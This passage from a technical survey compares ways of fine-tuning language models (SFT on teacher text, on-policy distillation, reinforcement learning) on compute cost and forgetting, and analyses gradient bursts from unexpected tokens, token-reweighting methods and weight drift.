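All three depend on an extrapolation. Lu's SFT scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts, and the 2 million figure comes from extending that trend, which Lu considers optimistic for SFT. The operation counts are also calculated for a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although the actual run used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better.

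The ratios cover only the step from 60% to 70%. Both routes start with SFT on teacher text for the first 400,000 prompts, which takes 3.8 units of compute for the student and 8.5 for the teacher. With that stage included, continuing with SFT takes about 3.4 times as much compute as switching to on-policy distillation if the teacher's answers already exist, and about 4.4 times as much if they don't. Most of the compute in the on-policy route still goes into SFT on a teacher's text.

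For reinforcement learning, Lu relies on figures from the Qwen team. Starting from a similar model that scored 55.0%, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. Lu also compared the methods directly by training Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then using the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps. Distillation also worked with shorter texts and smaller batches, so Lu estimates that it took 50 to 100 times less computation. But creating the teacher required reinforcement learning first, so the test shows how much less computation it takes to copy a strategy than to discover it.

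In *Lightning OPD*, Wu, Han and Cai (2026) ran a similar pipeline with one teacher, Qwen3-32B, for both stages. Their 8-billion-parameter student scored 63.7% on AIME 2024 after SFT and 68.5% after 150 steps of on-policy distillation. A 4-billion-parameter student with a smaller teacher went from 56.7% to 65.4%. With SFT alone, this smaller student's score levelled off at about 56% after 2,000 steps. With 500 steps of SFT followed by 150 of on-policy distillation, it scored 56.4%, about the same as after 3,000 steps of SFT alone.

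Wu, Han and Cai also tried a version in which the student writes all its answers before the distillation stage and the teacher scores them once. This cut that stage from 120 GPU hours to 30 for the larger student, which scored 69.9%. The student therefore learned as well from slightly stale text as from fresh text. Freshness mattered a great deal in the results on forgetting, but here they measured only maths and programming, the skills they were training.

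### Teachers that suit the student

A student model can learn at very different speeds from different teachers' texts. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) proposed a selection method called GRAPE. For each prompt, GRAPE collects answers from several models and keeps the one that is most probable under the student. The student is then trained on the selected answers with ordinary SFT.

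They tested GRAPE on prompts from two public collections of training data, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, and averaged the scores over tests of chat, knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming:

| Answers used for training | Examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable (GRAPE) | 350,000 | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| Random | 350,000 | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Least probable | 350,000 | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
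| All available data | 1.58 million | 33.2 | 26.9 | 42.4 |

All three models did better with GRAPE's selection than with 4.5 times as much data. The Llama model also beat the SFT version of Tulu 3, which scored 32.4, with about a sixth of the training computation. That fraction leaves out the computation used to score about a million candidate answers. Scoring a text takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, so the true reduction is closer to threefold. In a separate test on reasoning problems, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5 with GRAPE's selection and 38.8 with answers written entirely by the strongest candidate model, Llama 3.1 405B.

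A model's own answers are closer still, but they are not always the best training data. Zhang and colleagues trained base models on answers from a fine-tuned copy of the same base model. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 with these answers, compared with 36.8 with the original dataset. The researchers attribute the lower score to a loss of variety in the solutions.

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested the idea more broadly. Eleven teachers each answered the same 5,000 maths problems, and five students trained on each teacher's answers. Because the number of examples was fixed, the scores compare how much the students learned per example. These are some of the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, where surprisal is the average loss per token before training:

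| Teacher | Teacher's score | Surprisal | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 0.55 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 82.3 | 0.60 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 0.65 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 0.77 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 0.83 | 47.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4 | 1.36 | 42.7 |

The best teacher was neither the strongest nor the least surprising. This is compatible with GRAPE's success because all of GRAPE's candidates came from other models, so even the most familiar probably contained something the student model hadn't learned.

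Yang and colleagues suggest that a good target contains tokens to which the student assigns a low probability but still ranks near the top. A token with a probability of 0.001 might rank third or three-hundredth among the student's predictions, and it should be easier to learn if it ranks third. Their measure, the rank-surprisal ratio, divides the average rank of a text's tokens by their average surprisal, and a lower ratio indicates a better target. Its rank correlation with the students' final scores averaged 0.86, the highest of any measure they tried.

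Fit also matters when the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar scores. The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, learned more from the teacher whose most likely next tokens overlapped more with its own. A higher-scoring teacher can also make the student worse. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning fell back to about its level before that training when a 7-billion-parameter model with slightly higher scores taught it. The larger model came from the same family but had not had that training.

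Wu, Han and Cai found that students did worse when the teacher changed between stages. Their larger student scored 68.5% with Qwen3-32B as the teacher throughout, but 65.0% when QwQ-32B wrote the SFT answers and Qwen3-32B supplied the later targets. They argue that a mismatch must bias training, but their theorems only set an upper limit on the error, so the evidence of harm comes from the experiments.

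### Small students and strong reasoners

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) reported in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that students with 3 billion parameters or fewer often learn better from short solutions or weaker teachers. They trained students on correct answers to MATH problems and averaged the students' scores on five maths tests. The long and short solutions came from two 32-billion-parameter models. The last two columns compare teachers with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters.

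| Qwen 2.5 student | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

For the 3-billion-parameter student, the small teacher was the same model, so this row also compares training on self-generated text with training on a much stronger teacher's text. The two gave almost equal results. A mixture of one part long reasoning to four parts short scored 45.9, higher than either alone.

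These results are weaker evidence about learning speed than they seem. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the experiments and also reported the students' scores from before training. Most students had got worse, so the original comparison mostly measured which text did less damage. It also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which removed the harder problems on which a strong teacher is most useful.

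Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose reasoning tasks on which the teachers far outscored the students, and used all of each teacher's correct answers for training. Most students improved. Smaller students still did better with the weaker teacher on 8 of 11 tasks when the teachers differed in size, but on only 2 of 10 when they differed in length of reasoning. Where one teacher was much more accurate, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's. In a further test, the researchers traced most of the stronger teacher's advantage to the larger number of correct answers it supplied, and little of it to better reasoning. They ran most settings only once, on small test sets, so the counts are rough.

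Newer work doesn't support always preferring short text or weak teachers. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two equally accurate teachers, one of which had learned to write tersely. The student reached 56.9% with the terse teacher and 59.0% with the other. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) studied models that work through a computer's command line. Each teacher supplied 8,100 successful attempts at the same tasks, and the teachers that scored higher on benchmarks did not reliably produce better students.

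### Problems the model cannot yet solve

On hard problems, sampling a correct answer takes too much compute. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 32 attempts at each of about 17,000 competition-style maths problems and solved fewer than half of them. A model learns nothing from GRPO when every attempt fails, so training on a set of such problems eventually made only about 6% of them solvable. Adding easier problems did not help, because the model mostly kept improving at those.

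Qu and colleagues found that solutions written by people made poor targets for SFT and often limited what later reinforcement learning could achieve. They had more success putting the opening of a solution in the prompt and letting the model write the rest. The model then got some answers right, which reinforcement learning could reward. What it learned carried over to the same problems without the hint. On recent competition problems, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 48% to as much as 58%. The poor result with SFT was for solutions written by people, which are typically much terser than a reasoning model's output, so it doesn't contradict the large gains from SFT in Lu's experiments.

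A hint reduces the number of attempts needed to get a correct answer by raising the success rate, p. If p rises from 0.01 to 0.25, the model needs 4 attempts on average instead of 100. According to *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), training as if the hinted prompt were the real task creates a mismatch, because the model won't have the hint later.

### When each source is faster

Suppose a student's answer is correct with probability p and a teacher's with probability q, and the teacher's takes r times as much compute to generate. As a rough estimate, sampling from the teacher takes less compute per correct answer when p is below q/r. A 32-billion-parameter teacher needs about four times as much compute per token as an 8-billion-parameter student. If the teacher is right 90% of the time and its answers are as long as the student's, the break-even point is p = 0.9/4, or about 0.23. If its answers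 are twice as long, it is about 0.11. If the teacher's answers already exist, they require no new sampling, so using them takes less compute at any p.

This calculation only determines where to get the text, because a correct answer that is inexpensive to obtain is not always useful for training. Below the break-even point, and for facts the student has never seen, SFT on a teacher's text is normally faster. It is fastest when the text is somewhat surprising to the student but close to what it might have written. Developers can compare a few candidate teachers on a small sample before paying for a full dataset.

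Above the break-even point, on-policy distillation is the fastest method in these experiments, both per step and per unit of computation, if a suitable teacher is available to score the student's text. Reinforcement learning is slower but can improve the student beyond the level of any available teacher. On-policy self-distillation needs no stronger teacher, but the student must still generate new text throughout training.

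The fastest complete recipes train on both the teacher's text and the student's own outputs. Both Lu and the team of Wu, Han and Cai begin with SFT on teacher text, then switch to on-policy distillation. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that the same first stage made on-policy distillation work in runs that had been failing, because it brought the student's likely next tokens closer to the teacher's. Results for the 4-billion-parameter student suggest switching well before SFT stops helping, since 150 steps of on-policy distillation improved it as much as 2,500 further steps of SFT.

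## Why do unexpected tokens cause gradient bursts?

The gradient at each token depends on how far the model's prediction was from the target. A token to which the model assigned high probability produces very little gradient, while an unexpected one, with a probability near zero, can produce ten times as much. When many unexpected tokens push the weights the same way, they can cause a gradient burst, an unusually large update. Masking or down-weighting these tokens usually reduces forgetting, but the model also learns less from the text.

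### The gradient at one token

Before it assigns probabilities, a language model gives each token v in its vocabulary a score z_v, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u). If the target is token y, the loss is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ exp(z_u).

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

∂L/∂z_v = p_v − 1 for the target, and p_v for every other token.

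The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the predicted distribution minus a one-hot target, which puts all the probability on the target token y. A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises y's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the model's probability for y, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, use the general form of this rule, in which the target can be any distribution.

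The size, or norm, of the gradient is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In three simple cases it comes to:

| Target's probability | Other tokens | Loss | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | One rival at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 99 tokens at 0.01 each | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | One rival at 0.98 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

The last two cases have the same loss, but the gradient is larger when the model gives one other token most of the probability. The step then pushes that token down almost as hard as it pushes the target up, whereas with 99 alternatives it pushes each one down only slightly.

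The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, so the norm lies between 1 − p_y and √2 × (1 − p_y) and cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41. For a given target probability, putting all the remaining probability on one other token raises the norm by at most 41%. The loss has no upper limit. If the target's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles, but the gradient norm grows by only about 1%.

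In the apple problem, suppose that one other token has all the remaining probability at each position. The logit gradient over the whole answer then has a norm of 0.29 for the model's own wrong answer, 1.37 for the minimally corrected answer and 3.30 for the teacher's answer. The difference between the last two comes from the teacher's notation and phrasing.

### From logits to weights

The gradient on the weights is the logit gradient multiplied by the transpose of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of how much each logit changes when each weight changes. The weight gradient's norm can reach, but not exceed, the logit gradient's norm times the Jacobian's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) uses this relationship to bound the gradients of several reinforcement learning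 losses. The singular value has no fixed upper limit, so a logit gradient with norm 1.4 can produce a much larger gradient on the weights.

A large weight gradient can therefore come from a sensitive part of the network, even if the model was not very surprised. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) found evidence of this in preference training, where it defined a spike as a gradient norm more than twice the running median. Pairs of answers in high-curvature regions, where gradients are less reliable, produced spikes in 21% of the steps that included them, compared with 5% for other pairs.

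The size of a gradient burst also depends on whether the gradients from different tokens point in similar directions. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 tokens in a batch each contribute a weight gradient of norm 1, and the others contribute nothing. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their average over the batch has a norm of about 0.003. If they all point the same way, the norm is 0.1, about 32 times larger. A teacher's habits of notation and phrasing recur across answers, so the gradients they produce are probably more aligned than those from corrections to unrelated mistakes.

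Repeated epochs can also turn modest gradients into a large total change. For a target's probability to rise from 0.01 to 0.9, its log-odds must increase by about 6.8. The gradient shrinks as the probability rises, but at 0.5 it is still about half its initial size, so further passes through the data keep raising the probability.

Gradient clipping, a standard part of training, limits the size of individual updates by rescaling the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a threshold, often 1. Clipping leaves the gradient's direction unchanged, so the unexpected tokens still dominate the update, and the contributions of all other tokens shrink by the same factor.

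Adam, the usual optimizer, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If every gradient becomes ten times larger, both averages grow and the steps stay the same size. But if a steady gradient jumps to ten times its size for a single step, that step becomes about 1.8 times larger with the common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999. No single jump can make it more than about 3.3 times larger. The average of the gradient then carries the burst into the next few steps, while the average of its square makes later steps smaller.

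With gradient clipping and Adam, unexpected tokens affect the direction of an update more than its size. Adam also takes larger steps where gradients are similar from batch to batch than where they fluctuate, so a consistent teacher style could move the weights a long way without a visible gradient spike.

### Why a model's own samples mostly cancel out

Suppose the model samples the target from its own prediction. Token v is then the target with probability p_v, so the average one-hot target is p, and the expected gradient is p − p = 0. Xie and colleagues derive the equivalent result for a target distribution equal to the model's own. In the case where a rival token has probability 0.98, the model would sample the token with probability 0.01 once in a hundred attempts on average. The large gradient from that sample balances the small opposing gradients from the other 99. Training on unfiltered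 samples from the current model therefore changes it only through sampling noise.

The gradients cancel on average only when the samples follow the model's current distribution exactly. Sampling at a temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already likely, and training on the results makes the model more predictable. Gradients from the initial model p₀'s samples also stop cancelling once training has changed the model to p. Given the same prefix, their expected value is p − p₀, so a gradient descent step pulls the model back towards p₀. This may partly explain why replaying a model's own text protects older abilities.

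Filtering for correctness gives the samples something to teach. The probability of a correct answer, P, is the sum of p(y) over all correct answers y. The gradient of p(y) is p(y) times the gradient of log p(y), so dividing the gradient of P by P gives

∇ log P = average of ∇ log p(y) over correct answers sampled from the model.

SFT on fresh, correct samples moves the weights in the direction given by the right-hand side, so each small step raises the model's chance of answering correctly. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 moves them in the same direction. The two gradients differ in size by a factor equal to the share of correct answers. If all the answers are correct, filtering removes nothing and the expected gradient is zero again.

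Filtered samples can still contain unexpected tokens. Suppose that after "60 − 18 =" the model gives 52 a probability of 0.95 and 42 a probability of 0.05, and that only 42 can lead to a correct answer. Every answer that passes the filter then contains 42, and the logit gradient at that token has a norm of 1.34, the same as if a teacher had written it. But where the model's choice doesn't affect correctness, such as between "So" and "Then", the gradients still cancel on average, whereas teacher text produces a net gradient at both kinds of token.

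The cancellation requires many fresh samples. A model trained for several epochs on one saved answer per problem also fits the accidental wording of that answer, and this can happen without the gradients growing. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves, for a simplified model with a finite set of actions, that the gradient norm does not increase between refreshes of the samples. If the same is true of language models, the heavy forgetting after Self-SFT probably comes from many ordinary updates adding up.

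### Confident conflicts

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls cases like the one with a rival at 0.98 "confident conflicts". In these cases, the target has a low probability and the model's prediction has low entropy, meaning that it concentrates on very few tokens. One of the paper's examples is a training text that calls a ball a "truncated icosahedron".

They plotted the probability of each target token against the entropy of the model's prediction. SFT data contained a prominent cluster of confident conflicts, while the model's own outputs contained few, as expected, since a model rarely samples a token to which it assigns very low probability. In a pilot experiment, they excluded from the loss the tokens that ranked in the bottom 15% for both entropy and probability. They report that this nearly eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks.

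Their main method, EAFT, reduces the weight of such tokens without removing them. It multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the distribution over the 20 most likely tokens, divided by the maximum possible value, ln 20. For maths, the training data were 19,000 correct answers by a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Model and new task | SFT gain | EAFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | EAFT drop elsewhere |
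|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, maths | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, tool use | 0.9 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking, medicine | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| GLM4 9B, maths | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, maths | 22.7 | 21.7 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

The 32-billion-parameter model provides the best evidence of how much muting tokens reduces learning, because it learned a great deal and EAFT kept almost all of the gain. The 4-billion-parameter models gained so little from either method that their results are weaker evidence.

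Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to very large gradients that overwrite general representations. At the logits, however, a confident conflict produces a gradient at most 41% larger than an equally unlikely token in an uncertain context. If it does much more harm than that, the cause must be the Jacobian or which tokens the update suppresses. A confident prediction may be correct in many other contexts that use the same weights, so suppressing it could do wider damage than slightly lowering many weak alternatives. Masking an equal number of unlikely tokens in high-entropy positions would help test this.

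EAFT also suppresses corrections to confident mistakes. In the apple problem, the first 42 in the corrected answer is a confident conflict. If the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to 52 and 0.05 to 42, EAFT would give the 42 a weight of about 0.07, the same as it would give an unfamiliar word of equal probability. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes outdated facts harder to correct and preserves the model's confident errors.

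Cruder muting can do more harm than good. Training with the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy masked, whatever their probability, lowered the model's average maths score from 68.3 to 65.6, while EAFT raised it to 69.3.

### Masking by surprise alone

Wu, Tam and colleagues, who measured the perplexity of reference and self-generated answers, also tested a simpler mask. Before training, they used the original model to score every token in the reference answers. They then excluded from the loss any token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4), which removed about 20% to 24% of tokens.

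They compared several masks on Gemma 2 2B, training it to solve the Python problems in MBPP. The scores below are percentage changes from the original model:

| Tokens masked | Share of tokens | Change on other tasks | Change on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −38.2% | −21.8% |
| Random tokens | 25% | −8.6% | −15.6% |
| Least surprising tokens | 25% | −7.9% | −18.7% |
| Probability below 0.001 | 6% | −2.9% | −11.4% |
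| Probability below 0.4 | 24% | +0.4% | 0.0% |

Masking a random quarter of the tokens removed most of the forgetting, so the success of masking surprising tokens doesn't prove that they caused all the damage. Masking only the 6% of tokens to which the model assigned almost no probability worked even better, which suggests that these tokens are especially harmful.

The best mask stopped the forgetting, but the model did not measurably improve on MBPP, whereas training on its own correct answers raised its score by 5.7%. In three other combinations of model and task, masking raised the target score by 3.2% to 7.8%, so the model usually still learns something. But a fixed threshold removes every new idea to which the model assigned a low probability, along with the unfamiliar phrasing.

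Lowering the learning rate also prevented much of this damage. For Llama 3 8B trained on MBPP without a mask, lowering it from 2e-5 to 1e-7 reduced the performance loss on other tasks from 34.7% to 1.6%. This fits the finding by Joshi and colleagues that training settings explain much of the forgetting after SFT. Average perplexity can be a poor predictor of damage.

### Reweighting by probability

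In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrite the SFT gradient as an average over answers sampled from the model. Only an answer identical to the reference gets a reward, and its gradient is weighted by 1/p, where p is the model's probability of giving that answer. On this view, SFT works like reinforcement learning with a reward that grows as the reference answer becomes less likely.

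They argue that this inverse weight, 1/p, makes gradients excessively large and training unstable. But the model would sample the reference answer only a fraction p of the time, so the two factors cancel and leave the ordinary SFT gradient, which is bounded at the logits. The comparison is more useful for showing how much each method trains on unlikely tokens. SFT trains at full weight on a token with probability 0.01, while a model that learned only from its own samples would rarely encounter it.

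Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token and treats that factor as a constant when computing the gradient. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 maths solutions raised its average score on five maths tests from 15.9 to 18.0 with SFT and to 31.6 with DFT.

Other experiments suggest this advantage is less general. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, found that DFT makes a model's outputs nearly deterministic, which helps when a test samples answers at random. When they always took the most likely next token, SFT scored higher than DFT on 500 MATH problems for two of three models. DFT also doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. In the maths experiments by Diao and colleagues, it caused a smaller drop than SFT for Qwen3 4B (3.0 points against 4.6) but a larger one for GLM4 9B (8.4 against 6.0).

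DFT does worse than SFT when the text contains facts the model doesn't know. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that ordinary SFT is still better for learning new facts.

Sabbaghi and colleagues tried to preserve more of this learning. They asked how much a training step should raise the probability of an observed token if the aim is to match the teacher's distribution, rather than to memorize one sample from it. For a token with probability q under the student and p* under the teacher, the best step raises its log-odds from log(q/(1 − q)) to log(p*/(1 − p*)). SFT on text alone does not reveal p*, so InfoSFT replaces it with a constant, 0.93, based on the average probability that models gave to tokens in their own correct answers. The weight on the loss is

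w(q) = q × [log(0.93/0.07) − log(q/(1 − q))],

or zero if this is negative. It peaks at a probability of about 0.57. Very unlikely tokens get little weight, and tokens above 0.93 get none.

The four methods would weight the three cases from earlier, plus an even choice between two tokens, as follows. Ordinary SFT gives every token a weight of 1.

| Target and alternatives | Mask below 0.4 | DFT | InfoSFT | EAFT |
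|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, one rival at 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 0.5, one rival at 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.29 | 0.23 |
| 0.01, 99 others at 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 0.01, one rival at 0.98 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Adam largely ignores the overall scale of the loss, so mainly the differences within each column matter. Only EAFT treats the last two cases differently, giving full weight to an unlikely token when the model has no strong preference, because the other methods' weights depend only on the target's probability.

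Sabbaghi and colleagues compared InfoSFT with SFT and DFT on a set of chemistry questions, trying ten combinations of learning rate and training length for each method. InfoSFT gave a better trade-off between learning new abilities and keeping old ones than SFT or DFT. On tool use, models trained with SFT learned the new task more thoroughly but forgot more.

InfoSFT was less successful at teaching an unfamiliar format. Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on 70,000 answers from DeepSeek R1, each with a long reasoning trace between special tags before the final answer. On problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition, the model scored 43.7% before training, 52.4% after SFT, 47.5% after InfoSFT and 38.1% after DFT. InfoSFT and DFT gave so little weight to the unfamiliar tags that the model did not learn the format. One epoch of SFT made the format familiar enough for InfoSFT to train on it normally.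 After a second epoch, using InfoSFT, the model scored 50.9% on AMC and 20.8% on AIME 2024, the best AIME result.

Xie and colleagues explain that giving a token any of these weights, w between 0 and 1, is equivalent to training on a mixed target of w parts the observed token and 1 − w parts the model's current prediction. The second part produces no gradient, so a lower weight leaves more of the old prediction in place. A token can have a low probability because the choice of wording is arbitrary or because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and the weight treats both cases the same way. For the second part of the target, Xie and colleagues instead use a blend of the student's and a teacher's predictions. This can still guide the student when the observed token gets little weight, but it requires access to the teacher's probabilities.

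### What recorded gradients show

We found no study that records gradient norms at every step for one model trained with the same loss on its own text and, separately, on a teacher's. The idea that teacher text causes larger bursts therefore rests on the derivation, the distribution of surprising tokens and the masking experiments.

The closest comparison of SFT runs covers four teachers. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* trained Qwen3-32B on each teacher's text with identical settings. The norms below are averages over the last tenth of training:

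| Teacher | Turns per task | Final loss | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.063 | 0.46 |
| GLM-5 | 5.4 | 0.070 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 6.7 | 0.063 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.3 | 0.183 | 0.30 |

The text with the highest loss had the smallest gradients. This is compatible with the derivation, because a student that has matched its teacher's distribution has an expected gradient of zero even if the teacher's tokens remain hard to predict. Averages from the end of training are also weak evidence about bursts at the start.

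Length could also explain this, since the gradient norm falls steadily as the number of turns rises. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) found that the gradient averaged over an answer's tokens shrinks as the answer gets longer, roughly in proportion to 1/log T for T tokens. Teachers' reasoning is often longer than a student's, so a comparison that ignored length could hide a real difference between teacher and student targets.

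Training on a model's own samples can also produce gradient spikes, as reinforcement learning runs show. In *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity*, the gradient norm fell smoothly during SFT but fluctuated sharply during PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains on the model's own answers. The paper attributes much of the instability to answers with negative advantages, whose tokens PPO makes less likely, so the difference reflects the loss as well as the source of the text. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports gradient norms between about 0.01 and 10 in its reinforcement learning runs, with occasional spikes when the model used a search tool, but its gradient plots include no SFT on teacher text. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) compares using the same model as the teacher with using a different model, but it measures the gradient's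 direction and noise only at the starting model.

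## How far do the weights and internal representations move?

SFT on outside text usually changes a model's internal representations more than reinforcement learning does, even when both reach similar accuracy on the new task. But most of these comparisons change both the training method and the text. One study that changes little except who wrote the text also finds more drift when a teacher wrote it than when the model did. There is better evidence about which directions in weight space each method changes than about how far it moves the weights in total.

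### Measuring change in the weights

The simplest measures are two norms of the weight change, Δθ. The L2 norm was used above for gradients, and the L1 norm adds up the absolute changes. Both treat all weights alike, so they can't distinguish a change that alters the model's outputs from one that doesn't.

A Fisher-weighted measure counts movement more where the outputs are more sensitive to it. The Fisher information matrix, F, measures this sensitivity. For a small weight change Δθ, the KL divergence between the original and new output distributions is approximately ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ. F has an entry for every pair of weights, about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a 7-billion-parameter model, so researchers usually keep only the diagonal and compute Σ Fᵢ(Δθᵢ)². This version ignores how changes to different weights can reinforce or cancel each other. The result also depends on the inputs used to estimate F. Shenfeld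 and colleagues used examples from an older task.

When a model chooses between two tokens, one of which has probability p, the Fisher information for the gap between their logits is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so the same small change in the gap counts about 25 times as much at p = 0.5. The Fisher approximation to KL divergence is inaccurate for large changes. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.9 gives a true KL divergence of about 2.2, but the approximation gives 0.23. A Fisher-weighted measure taken at the original model can therefore greatly understate the effect of reversing a confident prediction.

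### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning changes only a small subnetwork even when it is free to update all of a model's weights, whereas SFT changes weights throughout the model. That would offer a simple explanation for reduced forgetting, since most of the network would stay exactly as it was.

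Shenfeld and colleagues traced the unchanged weights to rounding. Their models used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with between two and three significant decimal digits. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 7.6e-6 apart, so a change of less than half that is lost to rounding. An Adam step is typically no larger than the learning rate. At the 1e-6 that Lai and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, a single step would usually leave a weight near 0.001 unchanged, while at the 1e-5 they used for SFT, it could change the weight. The difference in learning rate could therefore make the reinforcement learning updates look sparse and the SFT updates look dense.

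When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in float32, which can represent much smaller changes, the models performed identically but the weight changes were no longer sparse. The changes also had full rank for every algorithm, meaning they were not confined to a few independent directions.

This undermines the idea of an untouched subnetwork, but reinforcement learning may still move many weights only slightly. Full rank also doesn't show how the movement is distributed, because a full-rank update can be large in a few directions and tiny in all the others. Both sides of this dispute compare reinforcement learning with SFT, so neither isolates the effect of where the training targets come from.

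### Which directions change

Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part measures how strongly the input points in one direction, multiplies that strength by a number called a singular value, and produces an output of that size along one direction. The parts with the largest singular values are called the principal directions, and they account for most of the matrix's effect on a typical input.

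*The Path Not Taken* (2025), by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, finds that reinforcement learning mostly changes weights away from the principal directions. It leaves the singular values almost unchanged and rotates the principal directions less than SFT does. SFT mainly changes the principal weights and distorts the singular values, yet its models performed worse.

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern in three stages. A limit on KL divergence keeps each update small. The structure of the pretrained weights then biases the update toward directions where the loss curves gently. Finally, bfloat16 rounding hides the smallest changes, which makes this bias look like sparsity. On this account, Shenfeld and colleagues are right about the rounding, but the pattern of unchanged weights still reflects a real bias toward some directions. The comparison again changes the whole training method, so it can't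 show that self-generated text causes the bias.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests why movement in the principal directions might be harmful. If a model already does well on an old task, the gradient of that task's loss is close to zero, so the damage from a small weight change depends mainly on the curvature, ½ Δwᵀ H Δw, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. For a large model, it is impractical to calculate H or to store the full Fisher matrix that could replace it, so the paper checks whether the principal directions overlap with the sensitive ones. In the first attention layer of three models, the principal block made up 5% of the matrix (measured in its singular directions) but held about 20% of the squared gradient, which is four times an even share, although most of the sensitivity was outside the block.

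The paper then adds a penalty to SFT for changing this block, leaving the rest of the matrix free to change. The penalty had a modest benefit for Qwen 2.5 7B trained on maths. Average scores on general benchmarks fell by 0.7 points with the penalty, compared with 1.4 after ordinary SFT, and maths scores rose by 2.7 points, compared with 1.3. For Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary SFT caused no average loss on the general benchmarks, and the penalty made almost no difference to those scores. Both versions of SFT used the same training text, so the comparison tests the effect of the direction in which the weights move, with the source of the text held fixed.

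### Measuring change in the activations

Cosine distance is one measure of representation drift. It is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between an input's activation vectors (hidden states) before and after fine-tuning, so changes in the vectors' length don't affect it.

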